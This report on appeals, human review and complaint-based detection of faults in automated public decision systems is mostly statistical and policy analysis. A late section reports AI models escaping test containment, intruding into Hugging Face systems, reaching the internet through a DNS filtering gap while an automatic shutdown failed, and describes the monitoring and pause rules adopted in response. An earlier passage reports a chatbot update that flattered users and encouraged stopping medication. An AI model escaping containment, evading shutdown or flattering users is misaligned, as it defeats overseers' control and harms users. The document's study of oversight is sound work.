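People who receive an automated decision generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023) that this is because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. That preference is reasonable for an applicant whose CV the software misread, because she can explain the mistake to a human reviewer. But it may be less good for fairness overall, because a reviewer who can be persuaded may also favour people who write well or have an adviser.

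Adding human oversight to the original decision may not make it seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional loan process with or without an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the process informed applicants, and a right to contest improved ratings of the procedure's fairness. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. Further analysis suggested that oversight could make the process seem less consistent and more biased, and that some people doubted an appeal would give them much influence.

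A later experiment was more favourable to human involvement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with software as more able and more benevolent than software alone. The results may differ because the human in the earlier loan scenario checked only the cases where the software had low confidence.

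These studies measured how people judged a process, and a process can seem fair while correcting few wrong decisions. Perceptions might still affect how many people appeal, since those who expect to be ignored have little reason to try, but none of the three experiments counted real appeals. People may also trust familiar procedures too readily. *Conceptualising Contestability* found that most submissions to the Australian consultation favoured existing complaints bodies and human review, and that few asked whether these would suit algorithmic decisions. A reviewer who is good at spotting caseworkers' mistakes may not think to check whether software counted a month's wages twice.

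### Using AI to handle appeals

The Los Angeles debt cases also provide some of the closest evidence on whether AI could help reviewers. The court's lawyers take an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that uses large language models to read the filings, assess whether each requirement is met and highlight the passages that support its assessment. A person then decides whether to accept each assessment.

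In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching many documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. The researchers chose quotations from the filings over free-form explanations because earlier studies had found that such explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations. They also changed defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy.

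The results are promising for appeals that depend on paperwork, but these cases had no defendant's argument to weigh. The assistant compared filings with a fixed list of requirements, but much of the evidence in a benefits appeal may be missing from the file. The reviewers were also students. They had more time than the court's staff, though, which probably made any advantage from using the assistant harder to detect.

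Colorado's August draft would have barred decision-making software from assisting the reviewer. It makes sense to bar software from giving the reviewer a second score, which the reviewer might just adopt. But it would be unfortunate if the ban also excluded a tool that finds a payslip contradicting the first score. Keeping the software that made the original decision out of the review is sensible, because a program that misread a date once will probably misread it again.

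AI would help the benefits authority more with refusals nobody has appealed than with existing appeals. A reviewer who takes 25.9% less time per file can handle about 35% more files in the same hours, but there are only 560 appeals a year, and reviewers already see nearly all of them. If they instead checked all 20,000 refusals with the same accuracy as before, they would correct 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong ones. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs.

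But they would also grant benefits to 900 people who did not qualify, which is 5% of 18,000. It would be cheaper to have AI pick out files with inconsistent documents and send only those to a human. This would miss wrong refusals whose paperwork looked consistent, so people would still need a right to appeal.

Fully automated appeals would be harder to defend. *Conceptualising Contestability* warns that automated reviews would probably face the same objections about dignity and individual justice as the original decisions. People who want a human reviewer because they hope to influence the outcome may also see little point in appealing to another program.

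### Testing whether a review is genuine

A reviewer who upholds every refusal without reading it leaves much the same paperwork as one who examines each case and agrees. An organisation can tell them apart by planting errors among the cases, timing reviews, counting disagreements and having a second person decide some of the same cases. Each method has weaknesses, so they are best combined.

The authority could estimate how many wrong decisions reviewers catch by adding invented files with known errors to their queues, as researchers do in experiments. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 wrong refusals, their estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The authority should also plant correct refusals accompanied by emotionally moving letters, since a reviewer who reverses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.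 The planted errors have to resemble those the system makes, because a test using missing signatures would reveal little about whether reviewers can spot double-counted wages.

The Los Angeles files averaged about 55 pages, so a four-minute review allows less than five seconds a page. Trained research assistants took 14.1 minutes to check a case against the researchers' guidelines. This gap is good evidence that the court's lawyers could not read everything. A long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, because a file can sit open on a screen while the reviewer does something else. Records are most suspicious when they show that a reviewer decided before opening the applicant's new evidence.

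Low disagreement between reviewers and the original decisions can mean that the decisions were good or that the reviewers missed errors. About half of the Los Angeles sample was drawn from all requests for default judgment, not just successful ones. The court had granted every request in that half except two rejected earlier for administrative errors. If 10% of the benefits authority's refusals are wrong and reviewers checking all of them reverse only 1% of the refusals, they must have missed at least nine in ten of the errors. High disagreement can also be misleading. The European professionals often overrode the AI without removing its discrimination. The pattern in Allegheny was more reassuring because staff overrode false flags more often than flags in general.

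**Blind second reviews.** A second reviewer decides the same case without seeing the score or the first reviewer's conclusion. The two will sometimes differ over a difficult file, so the authority should look for a pattern across many cases before blaming anyone. It also has to allow for agreement by chance. When two research assistants in Los Angeles checked whether a creditor had properly proved the balance of a debt, they agreed 92% of the time. Most files met the requirement, however, so they could have agreed about 84% of the time without comparing any details. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

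κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or 0.50, which is only moderate. The researchers therefore had three people assess each case independently and used the majority answer.

The benefits authority should draw some of its blind reviews at random from refusals that nobody appealed. If careful reviewers checked 400 of these refusals and found 40 wrong, the authority could estimate the error rate among unappealed refusals at 10%, give or take three percentage points. It would also know of up to 40 people it owes money, and it should reopen their cases without waiting for complaints.

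## Finding a systemic fault from individual complaints

A systemic fault is a defect that produces the same kind of error across many cases. The benefits authority's software, for example, counts wages twice after a change of employer, which causes 500 of the authority's wrong refusals each year. If one in ten of those applicants appeals, the authority receives 50 such appeals. Ten reviewers sharing all 560 of the year's appeals would each see the error five times, roughly once every ten weeks. Together they would grant 40 of the 50 appeals and correct those files. Each reviewer could do this conscientiously without suspecting a pattern, while 460 people stayed refused and the software kept making the same error.

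The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) handles disputes between financial firms and their customers. Its *Systemic Issues Insights Report* (2026) found that some firms missed early warnings because they treated complaints as "isolated events". One credit firm sent letters refusing customers' requests for hardship help, partly because its system generated a refusal whenever a case had the wrong status code. Sometimes nobody had assessed the request. After AFCA investigated, the firm searched its records and found 228 incorrect notices between 2022 and 2024.

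Many systemic faults cost each person too little to be worth a complaint. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) has handled around 570,000 complaints since 2018, according to Broker News' *AFCA complaints top 100,000 as advice and insurance issues grow*, while AFCA's work on systemic issues has returned A$392 million to 5.4 million people. They received about A$73 on average, and at least 4.8 million of them must never have complained to AFCA.

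Sometimes a single complaint is enough to find the fault. A reviewer who notices the same wages entered twice can ask an engineer to run a test file that includes a change of employer. Reviewers need not wait for a statistical pattern when somebody already knows the cause. Statistics are more useful for faults that nobody understands yet, such as a learned model underestimating one kind of applicant for reasons spread across hundreds of features.

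### Signals in the complaint records

The complaint rate is the easiest signal to track. The authority receives 5.6 appeals per thousand decisions, and a rise to nine would deserve attention. A rise in the total number of appeals might only mean that the authority had decided more cases.

When a group files more than its share of appeals, its overturn rate helps to show whether its members have more to complain about or are just more likely to complain. Suppose that applicants who recently changed employer make up 10% of all applicants and, apart from the double counting, resemble everyone else. They would file 101 of the 560 appeals, and reviewers would grant 53% of their appeals but only 27% of other people's. If they had been quicker to complain but had no better grounds, their overturn rate would not have been higher.

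Several complaints that give similar reasons can also signal a systemic fault. On a form with fixed categories, "you counted June twice" might be filed under "income dispute" with hundreds of unrelated complaints, so somebody has to read or sort the free text. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital system that grouped clinicians' written comments on an AI tool for drafting medical notes. The groups revealed types of error that might affect patient safety, but could not show how common those errors were because clinicians differed in how they gave feedback.

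A sudden shift in complaints after a software update is easier to interpret because it suggests where to look. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts served as a crude count of complaints and made it obvious that many people had the same problem. Some people's delusions also seemed to grow over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but accounts of these cases circulated as individual stories and prompted no response as decisive. That problem was also harder to fix, since there was no single update to withdraw. Comparing complaints before and after an update also cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start.

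### Testing a group's share of complaints

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms disproportionately. It runs while complaints are still arriving:

1. The administrator lists the groups to check, such as combinations of age and sex. Groups can overlap, and they need not be demographic.
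2. For each group, the administrator works out its *reference share*, μ⁰, which is its proportion of everyone subject to the system.
3. The administrator chooses a factor β for how much over-representation to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the group's true share of complaints, μ, is no more than β × μ⁰.
4. Each new complaint raises or lowers the evidence against the null hypothesis for every group.
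5. When the evidence for a group crosses a threshold, the administrator flags that group.

A group's share of complaints should be compared with its share of all the people the authority decided about, including those it approved. If the software wrongly refuses members of the group, their share of refusals rises along with their share of complaints, so a comparison with refusals alone would hide part of the fault.

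Suppose that the people who recently changed employer, 10% of all applicants, file nine of the first 30 complaints after an update. The authority compares two hypotheses: that their true share of complaints is 10%, and that it is 25%. A complaint from the group is 2.5 times as likely under the second hypothesis (0.25/0.10), so it multiplies the evidence by 2.5. A complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. Starting from 1, the evidence after 30 complaints is

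2.5⁹ × (0.75/0.90)²¹ ≈ 83

The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 20, so the authority has an alarm. Replacing one complaint from outside the group with one from inside it triples the evidence:

| Complaints from the group, out of 30 | Evidence | Alarm at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 9 | No |
| 8 | 28 | Yes |
| 9 | 83 | Yes |

Six complaints are twice as many as the three one would expect, but with so few complaints that could easily be chance.

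An ordinary significance test would be unsafe here because the authority wants to check the results after every complaint. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that even if nothing is wrong, one of the interim results may reach significance by chance. A conventional 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is applied once, but about a 19% chance of at least one if it is applied at ten evenly spaced points as the data build up.

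The threshold of 20 avoids this problem. If the group's true share is 10%, the next complaint multiplies the evidence by 2.5 with probability 0.10 and by 0.83 with probability 0.90. The average multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is never expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20.

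The authority can check after every complaint and stop whenever it likes, and its overall risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The same reasoning applies to a fair gambling game. If a thousand gamblers each bring $1 and leave if they reach $20, on average no more than 50 of them can reach it. Otherwise they would leave with more than the $1,000 that everybody brought, which cannot happen on average in a fair game.

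Abraham Wald introduced this form of test in 1945, and *Chiseling* (2025) notes that it needs the fewest observations on average when it compares two exact hypotheses. A poor choice of the second hypothesis delays detection but doesn't cause more false alarms. Over a full year, the double counting would give the group about 18% of appeals, not 25%. A test set up for 25% would need roughly 190 appeals, or four months' worth, to detect an 18% share, while one set up for 18% would need about 100.

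Dai and colleagues avoid having to guess. In their preferred version, each complaint multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (*x* − βμ⁰)

where *x* is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The stake, λ, works like the size of a bet against the null hypothesis. It starts at zero, and an algorithm adjusts it between 0 and 1 according to the complaints so far. With a constant stake of 1, nine complaints out of 30 would give evidence of about 35, still enough for an alarm. The adaptive version would take longer because it has to learn how much to bet.

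Checking many groups creates more chances of a false alarm, so the administrator multiplies the threshold by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the threshold rises from 20 to 580. The number of complaints needed for detection rises proportionally less, because evidence grows by multiplication. If the group's true share were 25%, the fixed test would need about 32 complaints on average to reach 20, and about 69 to reach 580.

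### What the vaccine and mortgage data showed

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US government's database of possible vaccine side effects, and they ran the test on them in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated the reference shares from national vaccination figures, and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm.

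When the researchers tested for at least double the reference share, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, although regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until that month. Testing for triple the reference share took 80 reports for the men and 302 for the boys. Studies confirming that young men were most at risk were published later. However, the researchers acknowledge that they already knew which side effect to examine. In early 2021, an administrator would have needed doctors' case reports to single out myocarditis.

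The second trial used about 183,000 real mortgage refusals by three of the largest American lenders in 2019. Dai and colleagues defined harm as being refused despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and checked 115 groups based on race, sex and age. Nobody had actually complained, so they simulated three patterns of complaints: applicants with healthier finances complained more often, everyone complained, or applicants with healthier finances complained less often. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting test first flagged a group.

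| Over-representation tested (β) | Healthier finances, more complaints | Everyone complains | Healthier finances, fewer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first group flagged had suffered, on average, 65% to 98% more of these refusals than applicants as a whole. A quicker test that relies on a large-sample approximation was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had suffered only 5% more refusals than average. The results suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which the method permits without new data. They also suggest that the test suits a large lender better than a small one. A benefits authority with 560 appeals a year would wait about a year for an alarm even in the top row.

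A lender may have had a sound reason to refuse an applicant despite a healthy debt ratio, so the trial shows only that the method can find a disparity in refusals. Someone would still have to establish the cause.

### What the test assumes about complainants

The false-alarm guarantee covers a group's share of *complaints*. To conclude anything about harm, the administrator has to make an assumption about who complains. Let *b* be the most that a group's complaints per harmful event could exceed the average for everyone. If the test shows that the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then

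*relative risk* ≥ β / *b*

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the overall rate. If no group complains more than 1.25 times as readily as average, a group with 1.75 times its reference share of complaints must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often.

In the worked example, β was 1, so the alarm showed only that the group's share of complaints was above 10%. If people who change jobs might be 1.5 times as ready to complain, the authority should test against 15% instead. Nine complaints out of 30 then give evidence of about 7, which is too low to raise an alarm. If the pattern continued to 18 out of 60, the evidence would reach 51.

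With stronger assumptions, the same result gives a minimum for the proportion of the group that the system has harmed:

*proportion harmed* ≥ (β − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the complaint rate among harmed members of the group divided by the average rate for the whole population, and *f* is the same ratio for unharmed members. If *t* is 2, *f* is 1 and β is 1.5, the system has harmed at least half the group. Complaints alone can't reveal *t* or *f*, so this calculation is better for judging how serious an alarm could be than for stating what share of the group was harmed.

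The basic model also treats complaints as independent. If a trade union sends its members a template letter, 20 complaints from one group may arrive in a day, and the test will count each as new evidence. The members may well have a genuine grievance, but the authority should know about the letter before it relies on the count. The test also cannot detect a fault that harms every group equally, because each group's share of complaints would stay the same, so the authority still has to watch the overall complaint rate.

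### Ratios from drug-safety monitoring

People who monitor drug safety often have reports of side effects but don't know how many patients took the drug. They use *disproportionality analysis*, which looks for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation works for complaints about software. In this invented example, the authority has 1,000 complaints:

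| | Wages counted twice | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 160 |
| Older versions | 40 | 760 |

*Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents* gives the two usual measures. The *proportional reporting ratio* divides the first share, 40/200, by the second, 40/800, which gives 4. The *reporting odds ratio* is (40 × 760) / (160 × 40), or 4.75. No alarm level is universally accepted, according to *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, but a common rule requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The example easily meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared of 49.

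These ratios are convenient for a provider whose customers won't disclose how many decisions they make, but they depend on all the other complaints. If the new version had also fixed several unrelated faults, so that other complaints about it fell from 160 to 40, the proportional reporting ratio would rise from 4 to 10 even if no more people reported double-counted wages. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that such analyses can neither measure risk nor establish cause, because the number of patients exposed is unknown. They are meant to suggest hypotheses for stronger studies. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains that news coverage, lawsuits and duplicate reports can also distort them.

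Often nobody follows up on a warning signal. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that researchers had not verified the vast majority of the published signals it examined, leaving pharmacists unsure which ones to take seriously. The benefits authority could end up in the same position if it bought monitoring software but assigned nobody to investigate its alarms.

### Public incident databases

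The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. It contained more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed its difficulties, including unavoidable uncertainty about what had happened. The authority's staff could use it to learn how similar systems have failed elsewhere, then check their own files for the same failures.

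The AI Incident Database is much less suitable for detecting a fault that recurs. Its rules, set out in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), distinguish an incident from a "variant", which involves the same system, causes and kind of harm as a known incident. The 500 refusals from the double counting could therefore appear as one incident with 499 variants, if anyone submitted them. The number of incidents would be a poor measure of the number of people harmed.

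Most cases of harm would never reach the incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an event must pass. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report must be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. Biases at each stage multiply. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter, about 26% of cases get through. With a 50% chance at each, only 1.6% do. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media is much more likely to get through than a wrongly refused benefit.

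Counts in the database reflect the habits of the people who report incidents, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out, and nearly all the reports come from English-language media. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI inflates the count, while familiarity reduces it because journalists lose interest in routine failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warned that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event that anyone would report. None of the incidents included a child's own account.

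### Proposals for aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, something between a complaints office and a public database. People report their experiences of one system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action agreed in advance. The researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

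Dai, Raji and colleagues use two American databases to illustrate the importance of combining reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that such patterns had prompted. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, look for side effects that appear more often than expected, and have discovered several that way. An authority could easily have each complaint answered and also count it to look for patterns.

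A provider that runs the scheme itself can see when it changed the software and can fix the software, but it can also ignore or conceal the results. An outside group can publish its findings but often lacks information and stable funding. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that the recommendation algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

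A government scheme could require some organisations to report adverse events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards using evidence to judge regulation. It says a scheme's designers must decide which events to report, what information to include, who must report, who may report voluntarily, and who receives the results.

### When the people harmed most complain least

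All these methods depend on complaints, and people with the least time, money or confidence may suffer the most errors and complain the least. Suppose the software harms one group twice as often as average, but its members are half as likely to complain when harmed. The two differences cancel out, so the group files exactly its reference share of complaints, and the evidence will not grow however many complaints arrive. The test limits false alarms, but the absence of an alarm should never count as proof that a system is fair.

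*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied how residents report problems such as fallen trees to their city. When several people report the same tree, the later reports show how quickly people in that area report a problem known to exist. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) summarises the results from more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago. Reporting speed varied substantially with residents' social and economic circumstances, even for similar problems.

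The method doesn't transfer directly to benefits, because two strangers cannot report the same refusal. But when the authority finds a fault, it can list everyone affected and see who had complained. Suppose it counted 500 people's wages twice, and that 42 of the 300 in cities appealed (14%), as did eight of the 200 in rural areas (4%). The overall rate is 10%, so rural applicants are 0.4 times as likely to complain as average. If they later filed half their reference share of complaints, the formula for relative risk would give 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. They would appear to suffer at least 25% more errors than average, despite complaining less. This assumes that they are equally reluctant to complain about other faults, so the result would justify an investigation but would not establish that they suffer more errors.

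Random audits are the strongest answer to the objection because they don't depend on complaints, but they find few cases from small groups. A group that makes up 2% of refusals would contribute about eight files to a random sample of 400, so the authority should deliberately check more files from groups that are small or complain unusually rarely. It can also combine audits with complaints. *Scaling the Queue* describes a model by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that does this for cities, using a small number of unbiased inspections to correct the bias in residents' far more numerous reports.

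Outreach can bring in complaints that people would not otherwise make. AFCA's *factsheet systemic issues* says that AFCA learns of possible faults from financial counsellors and community legal centres as well as from complainants. The benefits authority could also phone a random sample of people who did not appeal and ask whether the income on their refusal letter was right. Its complaint form should let people describe what happened without having to diagnose the software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that there has been little work on helping people without technical knowledge to report.

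### What an alarm should set off

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, already requires firms to look for patterns in complaints. Its *Regulatory Guide 271* (2020) defines a systemic issue as one that affects or could affect more than one consumer. Firms must encourage staff to escalate possible systemic issues, analyse complaint data regularly, pass suspected issues promptly to the right part of the business, and report internally on the outcome. Boards must decide who is accountable. Yet in 2025 the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) was still finding firms that treated complaints as isolated. Jacobson reports in *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights* that AFCA has also begun to see systemic issues where firms treat the output of automated systems as decisive without enough human oversight.

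A requirement to investigate "promptly" is hard to enforce, so the benefits authority should name an investigator and set a deadline. The investigator should be outside the team that runs the software and should receive the case, with every complaint behind it, on the day of the alarm. The decision on whether to suspend the system should not wait for the investigation to finish. The investigator might have ten working days to establish whether there is a fault, after which the case would go automatically to the board.

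The first checks should take little effort, because many suspicions will prove unfounded. AFCA's *Annual Review 2022–23* lists 1,574 potential systemic issues identified that year, 225 investigations referred to firms and 97 issues reported to regulators. The investigator can begin by removing duplicates, checking whether a campaign prompted the complaints, and confirming that the reference share is still right. The next step is to read the complaints and run pairs of test files that differ in only one respect, such as a change of employer. If the investigator finds no fault, the authority should record why, so that the next person to raise the same concern doesn't have to start again.

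If there is a fault, the authority has to re-examine similar closed cases from the day the faulty version came into use. After two years of double counting, the authority would have wrongly refused 1,000 people, of whom 100 had appealed and 80 had won. The review should cover the 20 who lost their appeals and the 900 who never appealed, even if a deadline has expired.

The authority should reopen these cases itself instead of inviting people to apply. The credit firm that sent the 228 incorrect notices contacted the customers and reassessed their requests where appropriate. Another firm in AFCA's report had left 2,315 error logs unread, so some customers' credit files still showed debts on closed accounts. That firm asked affected customers to opt in to an assessment of their losses. By February 2025, 92 had done so, and the firm had offered 58 of them a total of more than A$70,000, an average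 of over A$1,200 each. Inviting customers may have been reasonable in that case, since only the customer might know that a bank had turned her down because of the error. But the benefits authority has the wage records it needs to recalculate every payment, and people who did not appeal may not respond to an invitation either.

The people whose complaints exposed the fault should hear what happened. AFCA's *Systemic issues* explains that AFCA cannot keep complainants informed about a systemic investigation because the process is confidential. A complainant may get her own money back without learning that she helped thousands of others. The benefits authority could write to complainants when it fixes the software, which would cost very little and might make them more willing to report the next fault.

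## Reporting serious incidents and suspending a system

An alarm gives the benefits authority a reason to investigate, but the software keeps making decisions about 400 people a day until somebody intervenes. The authority can suspend the software or limit the damage in other ways. If the harm is serious enough, the authority or the software's provider may also have to report it to a regulator within days.

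### Six possible responses

The responses below are listed from mildest to most drastic. The suggested split of decision-making power is meant for the benefits authority, and a small employer would need fewer levels.

| Response | What happens | Who can order it | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cases | Reviewers recalculate the wrong files while the software keeps running. | Any reviewer | A record of which version decided each file |
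| Restrict use | The software can approve claims, but staff decide every claim it would refuse. | Duty manager | A setting that separates the two, and staff to take the refusals |
| Revert | The authority returns to the last version without the fault. | Duty manager, on an engineer's advice | A working copy of that version and the right to use it |
| Switch to manual processing | Staff decide every claim without a score. The software runs in the background so that engineers can study it. | Duty manager for one day, then the named executive | Enough caseworkers who can decide claims unaided |
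| Suspend | The software stops running, including for any other office that uses its scores. | Named executive | A list of everything that depends on the scores |
| Withdraw | The authority gives up the software for good. | The board | A permanent replacement |

Junior staff should have more power to stop the software than to restart it. A duty manager who needlessly switches to manual processing wastes a day's money, but restarting a faulty system exposes applicants to the same harm again. The executive should restart the software only after someone outside the team that runs it has confirmed that the repair works.

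Reverting to the previous version is often the quickest repair, but the authority may need the provider's cooperation. A provider that runs its software in the cloud may replace the old version for all customers at once, so the authority needs a contract that lets it restore that version. The old version may also contain faults that the update fixed.

Manual processing takes the most preparation. If a caseworker can decide ten claims a day, the authority needs 40 of them to handle the software's 400 daily claims. With only 25, it would leave 150 claims undecided each day, and 1,500 people would be waiting after two working weeks. Caseworkers who have always had a score may also struggle without one, so the authority should practise working manually a few times a year.

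The teachers' assessments that replaced England's exam algorithm in 2020 were a fallback too, although the regulator, Ofqual, had not planned to use them that way. Ofqual published A-level results on 13 August, after the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Two days later it issued rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, four days after the results were published, students could use their teachers' grades, or the algorithm's if those were higher.

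The teachers' grades used as the fallback were probably generous. About 38% of A-level grades were now A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. Some universities had also filled their courses by the time students got their new grades, so correcting a grade did not automatically restore the place a student had lost.

### When suspension is worth the cost

Suppose complaints after an update suggest a new fault that would cause wrong refusals in 3% of all decisions. The authority decides 400 people's claims a day, so the fault would wrongly refuse 12 of them. If each loses €900, together they lose €10,800 a day. Suspending the software and processing claims manually costs the authority an extra €6,000 a day, the cost of 40 caseworkers at €150 each.

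If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, suspension pays when

*p* × €10,800 > €6,000

or when the fault is more than 56% likely. In general, the threshold is

*p* > *C* / (*N* × *r* × *h*)

where *C* is the extra daily cost of manual processing, *N* is the number of decisions a day, *r* is the share that the fault would make wrong, and *h* is the harm from each wrong decision.

Somebody still has to estimate *p*. A statistical alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean a fault is 95% likely, because the likelihood also depends on how common such faults are. If engineers can run test files that afternoon, the authority will soon have a much better estimate.

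Restricting the software's use may be better than suspending it. The software could keep approving claims while staff decide the ones it would refuse. The authority normally refuses 80 people a day, and the fault would raise that to 92, so this would cost at most €1,380 a day at the same €15 per claim. If staff decide these claims correctly, they prevent all the extra wrong refusals, and the expected benefit exceeds the cost once the fault is about 13% likely. An authority that thinks the fault is 40% likely should therefore restrict the software, even though it couldn't justify the cost of a full suspension. Staff will know that the software would have refused every claim they receive, so the authority should mix in some that the software would have approved.

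The calculation also assumes that caseworkers make no more mistakes than the software does when it works properly. If caseworkers wrongly refuse four extra people a day, suspension costs another €3,600 and the threshold rises from 56% to 89%.

One person's loss can be much worse than the average of €900. Eleven people might lose €100 each while the twelfth is evicted and loses €9,700. The total is still €10,800. Back pay could largely compensate the first eleven, but it might come too late for the twelfth. When a fault could cause irreversible harm, the authority should act at a much lower probability.

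Some rights should not enter the calculation. If the authority has good evidence that the software refuses people because of their nationality, it can't justify continuing to use it on the ground that caseworkers would cost €6,000 a day. It also matters who does the calculation, because the authority pays for caseworkers while applicants suffer most of the harm from wrong refusals. An executive trying to stay within budget may find reasons to think a fault is unlikely.

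### OpenAI's pause and its failed shutdown

One remedy for this bias is to stop the system automatically unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI adopted such a rule for training its most advanced models after a serious incident in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models broke out of the environment meant to contain them and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

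Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI announced in August. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitoring starts with classifiers that examine the model's internal activity for each fragment of text it generates. The classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries then go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity.

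The same formula supports stopping by default here. If a missed escape would do a hundred times as much damage as an unnecessary pause, stopping is justified even when an escape is only 1% likely. Stopping a benefits authority's software for every unexplained alarm would be harder to defend, because a long backlog would also leave people without money.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If staff had stopped the model 30 minutes after the alarm, it would have run for at most 45 minutes after the breach instead of up to 165. TechSpot's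 *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second training pause in three months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days.

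In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a large improvement if it works in a real emergency. The September failure is a good reason for any organisation to test its off switch regularly on a running system, including cases where the automatic mechanism fails and a person has to step in.

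### Duties to correct, suspend and report under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for faulty high-risk systems among providers, deployers and public authorities. Most of the procedure is in *Article 20*, *Article 26*, *Article 73* and *Article 79* of the European Commission's online edition.

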